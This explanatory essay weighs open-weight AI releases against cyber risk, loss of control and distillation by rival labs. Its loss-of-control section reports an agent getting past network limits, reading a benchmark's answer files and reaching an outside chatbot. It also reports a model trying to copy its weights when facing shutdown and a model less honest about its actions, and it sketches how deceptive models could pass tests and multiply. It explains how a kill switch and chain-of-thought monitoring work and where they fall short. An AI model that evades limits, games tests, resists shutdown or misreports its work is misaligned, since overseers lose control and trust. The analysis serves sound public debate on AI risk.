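If maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can handle, another model that is good at finding flaws adds little to their defences, but it gives a tool to every attacker who downloads it. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one attacker can try the same method on thousands of weak targets, while defenders have to secure each system separately. Many of the weakest systems belong to local governments, small businesses and volunteers, who may not receive AI's help with defence even if it helps defenders more than attackers overall.

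Open models could narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by making repairs cheaper. A hospital's IT contractor might use one to find every machine that needs a patch and test the patch overnight, without sending network details to an outside company. But a model several months behind the frontier would be good enough for most of this work. Attackers would benefit from a frontier release immediately, especially against organisations that have not finished patching.

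An open model that could repeat OpenAI's Linux run would be a much larger step than GLM-5.3. A government or a rich criminal group could already afford the $1.2 million of computing. If the usual lag of four to seven months holds, such a model would appear between about February and May 2027. By roughly then, Linux maintainers need to have fixed the flaws and users need to have installed the fixes. In early November, Anthropic's Claude helped expose a separate Linux flaw that attackers could use over the internet on about two million servers. The project had released its fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still preparing theirs at the end of the month.

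## Loss of control over the model itself

In the third route to catastrophe, the model pursues something people don't want, and people can't correct or stop it. Unlike a biological attack or cyberattack, this doesn't require anyone who wants to do harm. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have this route in mind. Survivors of a pandemic or a wave of hacking can rebuild, but people might never take back control from AI systems that were better than them at science, strategy and persuasion.

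People can lose control of a model that isn't conscious or malicious. A bad aim only means that the model keeps steering towards an unwanted result and works around whatever gets in the way. Alignment is the work of making models reliably do what people intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

### How it could happen

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can strengthen unwanted ways of getting them, such as lying about a failed task. Suppose a very capable model picks up bad aims this way but behaves well whenever it appears to be under test. Its developer sees good results and publishes the weights. Thousands of people run copies, some with the safeguards removed, and a few give a copy money, internet access and permission to act unsupervised. Some copies obtain more computers, run more copies and help build stronger systems with the same aims. Eventually these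 systems control so much that people can't shut them down.

| Step | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model with bad aims passes its tests | Labs have caught misbehaviour in tests; nobody can be sure they catch all of it |
| A developer publishes the weights | Routine for models a few months behind the frontier |
| Copies run where the developer can't correct them | Routine |
| A model gets round the limits its operators set | Happened at OpenAI in July and September |
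| A model tries to copy its own weights | Seen in tests |
| Copies support themselves and multiply without human help | No known case outside tests |
| Models help build stronger models | Routine in labs, under human direction |
| People permanently lose control | Never |

Hidden aims are hard to test for, because a model that fooled its testers would look the same to them as one with no hidden aims. One check is to read the model's chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But Fortune (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models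 learn to lie in their chain of thought.

In the best-known test of self-copying, from December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's o1 tried to copy its weights elsewhere when the test led it to expect shutdown and replacement, as Mowshowitz recalls. An open model could skip this step because its weights are already on a public download site, so it would only need somewhere to run.

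Running a copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 costs about $35,000 a month. If each copy brings in less than that through work, fraud or theft, the copies run out of money and stop. If each one brings in $70,000, it can pay for itself and one more, so the number of copies doubles every month and one copy becomes about a thousand in ten months. Hosting companies would presumably notice and close some accounts, so the copies would have to earn more than $70,000 each to keep doubling. A model with 20 billion weights could run on a hijacked laptop for free, but it would be much worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

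### How OpenAI stopped a misbehaving model

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to find obscure information in a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the task was to find out about a person from clues in a blog post. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried other search engines, but the system blocked it. The agent then guessed that the question came from a published benchmark, found the benchmark's files in the stored copy and searched them for the answer.

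It then found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it tested the connection with a simple question about France before sending 18 requests for help with its task. OpenAI's automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the one involved. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training the others on 1 October, after 11 days. As far as anyone can tell, the agent was still just trying to finish its task. The incident is good evidence that models can get round limits while pursuing an ordinary goal, but it isn't evidence of hidden aims.

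In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can halt a model's output across the company's research computers. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model gives the job output only if Control Room has confirmed that the number is valid. If someone cancels the number, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores Control Room's recent answers instead of checking on every request. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails.

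The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring program gives the order. Under the procedures that OpenAI announced in August, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they must stop the run. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour after a monitor detected it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or published independent test results for it.

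After the pause, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking permission. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later releases.

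An open developer can also withhold a model if it finds such a fault before release, but it has no equivalent of Control Room for copies that people have already downloaded. Control Room works because every request passes through software that OpenAI runs. People who download weights choose their own software, which can operate without anyone's permission.

### Greenblatt's thresholds

Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated the deaths that open models might cause through biological weapons, thinks the case against open weights becomes much stronger once models can either replicate and adapt autonomously or speed up AI research considerably, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Algorithmic progress means getting more ability out of the same computing power. A model that sped up research this much would help whoever holds it build stronger and possibly less controllable systems. A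 model that could replicate and adapt autonomously could carry on after its owner lost interest or tried to stop it.

Closed models have probably passed the first. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that scores on the company's index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI. That share of the extra 0.9 gives

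1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This figure covers all progress, including what Anthropic gets from using more computing power to train its models. METR is confident that training compute has not been growing faster than before, so algorithmic progress alone must have sped up by more. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from extra compute and that half has continued at its old pace, the speed-up s in algorithmic progress satisfies

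0.5 + 0.5 × s = 1.7

so s is 2.4. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3. The same calculation then gives an s of about 1.5, which is right at Greenblatt's threshold.

These figures could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't determine whether the figures are too high, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

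Other estimates start from how much faster researchers work. In a July note, METR (2026) considered a researcher who used to spend half their time writing code and now produces eight times as much of it. One standard formula from economics gives an overall speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. But faster staff don't speed up a lab's overall progress by the same factor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would need to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said they were 12 times as productive are weak evidence, and METR treated them that way.

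Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it estimated a 1.88-fold speed-up and decided the model fell short, although 32 of 100 reruns of the statistical analysis gave 2 or more. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

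None of these systems fully automates AI research. METR thinks Mythos 5.2 probably can't do so at Anthropic, and OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). But Greenblatt's threshold is much lower than full automation. In a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company for overlooking the danger of a large speed-up before full automation.

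Open models are probably still below the 1.5 mark. By most estimates, they are comparable to closed models from the spring or summer of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, which would have sped up overall progress by much less. If open models stay four to eight months behind, people will be able to download one as useful for research as Mythos 5.2 between about March and July 2027. Its effect would depend on who used it, because Anthropic's gains also come from its expert staff and large amounts of computing power.

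The replication threshold is harder to judge because replication takes several skills at once. A model has to get computers, pay for or steal them, install itself and avoid being shut down for months. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have shown some of the hacking skills in tests, but a successful break-in doesn't show that a model could do the rest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed autonomous replication among the abilities OpenAI was still learning how to test, separate from biology and cybersecurity, for which it had mature tests. Open models have probably not crossed this threshold either, though there is less evidence. A model below it at release could still cross it later, since users can give it new tools and training.

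### Whether the closed lead protects people

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that governments can't wait for a first disaster to alert them to an AI takeover, as they could with hacking or bioterrorism. He compares a hostile AI to Japan before Pearl Harbor, hiding its intentions until it is ready to strike, but thinks a superintelligent AI wouldn't misjudge the moment. He is still neutral on open weights because he expects aligned closed models to use their six-month lead to warn people and prepare, and to keep the advantage afterwards.

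This depends most of all on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander admits that nobody can align them yet. Closed models that shared the open model's faults might give no warning, or might be dangerous themselves.

A closed lab's lead over open developers also has to last, and pausing for safety shortens it. If open developers continue at full speed, a four-month pause uses up a four-month lead. AI-assisted research could widen the gap in ability, but only if it speeds up the closed lab more than open developers. A lab that doubles its pace makes a year's worth of its old progress in six months.

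Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues, has made a stronger version of the argument. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) criticizes such scenarios for leaving out open models. In the discussion under the essay, its writer asked why a rogue model would be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning a year later, when anyone could download one just as capable. Kokotajlo replied that by then many far stronger systems would be working in the economy and the military. He said they would probably catch any terrorists who used the open model, and could limit the damage if they didn't, but he was not confident of this.

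The reply is reasonable if progress is extremely fast and the strongest systems are on people's side. It fails if attack is much easier than defence, since a defender with better AI may still have no vaccine. It also fails if progress is slower, because the gap between the open model and its guardians would be smaller. The guardians would also have to watch many private computers to find the dangerous copies. Mowshowitz expects governments to end up with something close to mass surveillance if sufficiently advanced open models spread. That surveillance would keep humans in control, but people would lose much of the freedom that open weights are supposed to protect.

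Mowshowitz is a little more hopeful than Alexander that there will be warnings. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, people will probably misuse open models and cause smaller disasters before anyone loses control. Such a disaster would show that criminals could use the model, but not whether the model had aims of its own.

Alexander also assumes that people today can use an open model but not improve on it. He worried more about open AI in 2016, when it seemed that anyone with a leaked algorithm might run their own frontier lab. His assumption is mostly true of people without much computing power. It stops being true at roughly Greenblatt's first threshold, because a model that speeds up AI research makes it easier to build a better one.

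### Closed labs have not solved alignment either

Defenders of open weights can point out that the two clearest cases of agents escaping their limits in 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the September incident, happened at a closed lab. Closed labs also have far more computing power than someone renting a few servers, and they use their models to design the next ones. If a takeover began today, it would more likely begin inside a lab than in a downloaded copy.

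That is a strong argument against trusting the labs, but a weaker one for publishing the weights. In September, OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped the run and abandoned the model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it has also cut its training clusters off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Publishing a badly aligned model would create copies that nobody could correct in this way.

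The argument gets stronger if the labs' monitoring misses serious failures, or if commercial pressure stops them from acting on what they find. A closed model that had copied itself to outside computers would be no easier to recall than an open one. But the argument would fail if the labs solved alignment. Closed models would then be safe, while anyone with an open model's weights could still retrain it to pursue other goals.

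### Whether open models make a takeover less likely

Greenblatt has argued that releasing models below the two thresholds probably does more good than harm, even if it helps amateurs make biological weapons. With the weights, safety researchers outside the labs can retrain a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal calculations. Widely available models also show the public and governments what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks this reduces the risk of a takeover and of a small group using AI to seize power.

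The argument works because Greenblatt thinks the risk of a takeover is very high, at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across possible futures. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Set against it is Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 extra expected deaths a year from open models that help make biological weapons:

100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 1/16,000

Each year of open release only has to reduce the larger risk by one part in 16,000 to offset its harm, and some useful research and a better-informed public might well achieve that. But this result depends heavily on the estimate that the larger risk is 20%. If it is instead 0.02%, each year of release would need to remove a sixteenth of it, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt agrees that open release would probably not be worthwhile if governments and companies were going to handle the later risks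 competently.

Even so, Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, because they would lead to deaths and their benefit is uncertain. Greenblatt also thinks a company that made one unilaterally would be acting aggressively. The advice, mainly for people worried about a takeover, is to put their political effort into something other than fighting open weights.

Open weights may help safety research too little to support the argument, because outside safety researchers seem to work mostly with small models. Open models also help people outside the labs make AI more capable, which could offset some of the safety gains. Greenblatt expects this kind of harm to outweigh the benefits past the thresholds.

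Labs could provide much of the research benefit without publishing the weights. Mowshowitz points to a proposal by the researcher Neil Chowdhury to give outsiders such access to a model's internal workings. Greenblatt accepts that better access for safety researchers would make open weights much less valuable. But letting researchers download the weights risks a leak. In 2023, Meta gave researchers download links for the first Llama model, and the weights soon leaked.

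## What rival labs and other countries gain

A developer that publishes weights can't choose who benefits, and some of its competitors will download them. Critics of a frontier release worry about market share, but they also argue that a closer race leaves labs less time for safety work and could help an authoritarian government build the strongest AI in the world.

### What comes with the weights and what doesn't

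| What a rival lab gets | How it can use it | What it could get from a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| A model to run | Sell it, or put it to work on the lab's own research | Paid access, on the developer's terms |
| A base to fine-tune | Skip the most expensive stage of training and add new skills | Only the fine-tuning services the developer offers |
| Unlimited outputs | Train its own model on them | Outputs until the developer bans the account |
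| Full chains of thought | Teach its own model to reason the same way | Often only a summary |
| The model's design | Copy the parts that work | Guesses |

DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 by further training Qwen and Llama models, whose weights Alibaba and Meta had already published. Others have done the same on a large scale. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026.

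Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the model's design, because the model can't run without it. Knowing what worked for a stronger lab can spare a rival some experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Epoch AI found that at three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took up less than half of each company's research computing. If labs do save experiments by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their computing on the final run. MiniMax's figures fit this and Z.ai's don't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

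A rival receives one finished model. It does not get the training data, the computing power, the staff who know how to build the next model, or the environments, which are the practice settings where a model learns by reinforcement. A typical environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests to check whether the model has fixed it. Meanwhile, the developer can keep improving its own model.

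A strong model can help replace some of the missing pieces, though. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba had used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and research model design. Z.ai had Claude write training tasks, solutions and tests, and grade other models' outputs. Both companies had to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China. A lab with the weights of an equally good model could do this work on its own machines for as long as it liked.

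### How distillation works

In distillation, a lab trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this authorised distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and distinguishes it from adversarial distillation, in which a lab copies someone else's model without permission.

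With a reasoning model as the teacher, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The lab collects problems whose answers software can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The teacher works through each problem, and the lab saves the chain of thought as well as the answer.
3. The lab throws out the attempts that ended in a wrong answer.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, as it would with any other text.
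5. It can then put the student through reinforcement learning of its own.

Reasoning models suit distillation because reinforcement learning can only reward a success once the model has had one. If a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, the lab has to generate 1,000 chains of thought, on average, to get a good one. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs only two. The teacher's chain of thought also shows the student every step, including where the teacher corrected a mistake, whereas the answer alone shows very little about how to reach it.

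Someone who holds the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token before picking one. The original form of distillation, from 2015, works this way. These probabilities give the student much more information than the single token the teacher chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, points out that this isn't possible through the programming interfaces that companies sell, because they don't reveal enough.

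The student can also write its own attempts and learn from the teacher's judgement of them. Alibaba reported in 2025 that a Qwen3 model trained this way scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME maths contest, compared with 55.0% for one that only copied saved answers. This method needed about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning would have used. Researchers have found similar methods that work without the teacher's weights, but having the weights makes the process simpler.

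### How much a student can learn

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on how it built the model, contains one of the clearest public comparisons between reinforcement learning and training on another model's output, though it is almost two years old. DeepSeek used two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems. It trained the other on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

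| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy did better than the self-taught copy on every test. On the AIME, distillation closed more than three quarters of the self-taught copy's gap with R1. On the science questions, it closed less than half, perhaps because those questions require more factual knowledge, and a smaller model has less room to store it.

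The 800,000 examples were probably cheap to make. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of contest questions. If every example were that long, the whole set would be about 7 billion tokens and cost around $14,000 at roughly $2 per million tokens.

Distillation also helped very small models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but they didn't get meaningfully better at AIME math problems. A distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on the contest, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The distilled model's skills were still narrow, and GPT-4o beat it easily on the science questions.

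DeepSeek ran these tests on its own models, and reinforcement learning methods have improved since. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building R1, which had to exist before other models could be trained on its outputs. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that surpassing human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

*The Distillation Game* (May 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer teacher models. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, has about 3 billion weights. It scored 0.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, before extra training, and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, it scored between 52% and 55%.

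The gains on MATH, a harder set of problems, were much smaller. The student scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12% and 16% after training on the teachers' reasoning. This small model probably learned from the reasoning to write out its working, which is enough for many school problems but not for contest ones. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, partly to make copying harder.

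Some people who train models think outsiders overrate distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the American lab Zyphra, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Zyphra itself distils from other models, because paying human experts to write examples is slower and much more expensive.

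Lambert makes a similar argument about cost. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A lab can't copy them from another company's model, so it still needs a lot of chips. Copying from a particular teacher model can also make the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. But Lambert expects large, quick gains when a lab distils a skill it has no training method for.

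In August, the analyst Ben Thompson wrote that labs were now using stronger models during reinforcement learning itself. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, replied that Chinese labs couldn't afford to use Claude Fable this way, and that models that grade other models' work are too unreliable to add much. Published weights would weaken the cost objection, since a lab would pay only for computing, but they wouldn't make the grading more reliable.

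### The disputes over copying Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, mostly about programming, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic traced the accounts through payment methods, timing and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

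Anthropic's September report describes a much larger operation by more labs. The periods differ, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

| Lab | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
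| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

Lambert thought the February figures for DeepSeek were too small to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference to a model's later training. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens of such data, and ten times as much would have been reasonable.

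By the same arithmetic, Alibaba collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, and the argument that DeepSeek used too little to matter no longer holds. But the number of exchanges overstates how much training data the labs got. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, which means many of these exchanges were answers to ordinary customer requests.

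Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The fake accounts and stolen card details that Anthropic describes are fraud. It is much less clear whether training on a competitor's outputs is wrong in itself, and most labs do some version of it.

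The US government joined the dispute in July. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Michael Kratsios wrote on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also said it had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US doesn't allow companies to sell to China, and had used others in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones and threatened sanctions.

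Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. He objected to distillation done covertly and on an industrial scale.

Hamit (2026) reported the next day, in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, that Moonshot had not publicly responded and that the Chinese government had rejected similar claims before. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

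Others doubted the timing. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and K3 on 16 July, but Anthropic switched Fable off between 12 June and 1 July, so it was on sale for only about 18 of the 37 days before K3 appeared. That is enough time to collect a lot of text, but not much to train a model of 2.8 trillion weights on it.

Some evidence suggests that the training data for Moonshot's Kimi K3 included text written by Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users shared a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude, and that an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose, since the web now contains plenty of Claude's writing.

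Anthropic's September figures make it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude. They don't support the claim about Fable, because Anthropic describes campaigns against its older Opus models and says only one distillation case involved Fable. That case seems to be Z.ai's.

### What open weights would add

Chinese labs went to great trouble to get Claude's outputs, which suggests the outputs were worth having. A lab with a frontier model's weights would get more with less effort. It could see the full chain of thought and the probability of every possible next token, and nobody could cut off its access. It could also buy outputs from any company that hosts the model.

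Open weights would also remove the limits on what a rival can copy. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems. Anthropic says its safeguards spoiled so many of the answers that Z.ai gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which it thought had weaker protection. The safeguards didn't stop GLM-5.3 from becoming the best open model for hacking, but they did keep the strongest hacking skills on public sale out of its training data. With Fable's weights, Z.ai could have removed the safeguards and collected as many answers as it wanted.

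Blocking dangerous subjects gives only partial protection. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The distilled model gained general reasoning ability without the safeguards. K3's weak results on exploits suggest that the effect has limits.

The disadvantage of downloading a model is that the rival lab has to run it itself or pay a host. A lab that uses Claude through fake accounts is also using Anthropic's chips, which Lambert thinks is a large part of the attraction for labs that can't buy enough of their own. Even a small lab can afford to rent the three or more servers needed to run a model the size of Kimi K3, but running it at the scale of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is expensive.

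The evidence suggests that open weights help rivals more than restricted access does. We don't know how many months more, because nobody has measured how far behind Chinese labs would be without distillation.

### The lead as a safety margin

A lab that is well ahead can pause to test or repair a model without losing its lead. OpenAI lost 11 days when it paused training in September, which is 9% of a four-month lead or 18% of a two-month lead. A lab with no lead falls behind as soon as it pauses, and critics of open release fear that it would look for reasons not to pause.

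The share of this margin that a release would destroy depends on how the rival uses the weights. Suppose lab A is four months ahead of lab B and publishes its best model. B can offer the same model to its customers the next day, so A loses its lead in products. A still has its data, environments, chips and staff, so it should finish the next model first. But B starts from A's weights instead of its own weaker ones, and might finish two months after A instead of four. In that case, if A publishes every model, B never falls more than two months behind.

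The pressure on a leading lab comes mostly from its closest competitor. In July, the two best closed models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI and Anthropic were already under pressure from each other. If either had released its model's weights, the main effect would have been on the number of other labs close behind them, with less effect on the race between the two.

Having more labs near the frontier raises the chance that one of them is careless. If each lab independently had a 2% chance of a disastrous accident every year, three labs would have about a 6% chance of at least one accident that year, and twelve labs about 22%. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of labs whatever the true figure is. Two or three companies in one country could also agree to slow down much more easily than a dozen companies in several countries.

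This argument assumes that labs use their lead to work on safety. OpenAI did so when it paused training and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. But a lab can also use its lead to make money or build the next model sooner, and Anthropic has been speeding up its research while it is ahead. A shorter lead reduces safety only if the lab would have used the extra time for safety work.

### Democracies and authoritarian states

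In the statement that Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei writes that his greatest concern is authoritarian governments, above all China's, building stronger AI than the United States has. They could use it to win permanent military superiority or to repress their own people more thoroughly than has ever been possible. His second concern is terrorists and hackers misusing open models.

Amodei says his first concern doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies publish their weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives to the Chinese army. But an American company that published a frontier model would also be giving it to that army, and to everyone else.

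Government users in China already work with commercial models. Anthropic says Moonshot passed requests to Claude from a person probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted help using footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to decide whether someone was behaving unusually. It says DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a system to compare people's movements with police records. These users thought they were using Chinese models, and Anthropic found out about them only because the requests reached its servers.

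Amodei says distillation can already bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. If an American lab released the weights of one frontier model, China would therefore get roughly what it would otherwise have had a few months later. This head start matters little if armies and police forces take years to put a new model to use, but it matters more if AI speeds up AI research so much that a few months' lead keeps growing. A policy of publishing every frontier model would matter most, since it would permanently remove most of the gap.

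People outside the United States may not see an American lead as a safety margin. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the goal of an American memo on distillation is to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with America's interests. That suspicion would be reasonable even if Amodei is right about what an authoritarian government would do with the strongest AI.

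### Whether computing power matters more

The most common reply is that the race depends far more on chips than on published weights. Amodei largely agrees about chips. He argues that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. He wants tighter export controls and action against large-scale distillation. Lambert thinks limiting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation, which seems almost impossible to prevent.

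The Insider reports that within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. A better model would not have fixed the shortage.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how labs with less computing power can compete by innovating faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, or training on the leaders' outputs. Only faster innovation gives them a chance of getting ahead, while the other two mainly help them catch up. Epoch AI adds that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps these labs more than it helps the leaders, since a lab with ten times the computing power keeps its advantage if both gain equally.

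When a lab releases a frontier model as open weights, every lab behind it gains, while the lab that publishes the model learns nothing from the release. Access to chips probably determines who leads in the long run, but it is a weaker guide to how far behind the other labs are, and the safety argument depends on that distance.

Ideas leak even when a lab keeps its weights closed. This weakens the case for closed weights, but leaks are slower and less complete than a download. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, but a former employee who may remember how a training method worked can't memorize 2.8 trillion weights. Anthropic's attempts to block copying have also had mixed success. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group.

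### Release as a competitive weapon

Publishing weights can also hurt rivals. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through the court case Musk v. Altman.

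An open model can discourage new competitors because investors are reluctant to back a company whose product is about as good as something people can download for free. When OpenAI considered releasing a model at GPT-3's level in 2022, GPT-3 was already two years old and OpenAI had better models, so the release would have put off newcomers without helping serious competitors learn much. Publishing a frontier model would also put off newcomers, but serious competitors would learn a great deal from it. In the end, OpenAI didn't publish another open language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

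Chinese companies now put this kind of pressure on American ones. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handle close to 60% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, almost three times their share in January. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for good value. Rogin and Frankel also report that AI-related companies produced about 80% of the American stock market's gains in 2025, so a serious setback for OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt many investors who own no shares in either.

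The effect of price pressure on AI safety is uncertain. Labs that earn less have less to spend on training, which could slow the race and leave more time for safety work. But they also have less to spend on safety teams, which bring in no revenue. Companies with other sources of income, such as Meta and Amazon, can afford to give models away for much longer than a lab that depends on selling access.

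### Help for American firms

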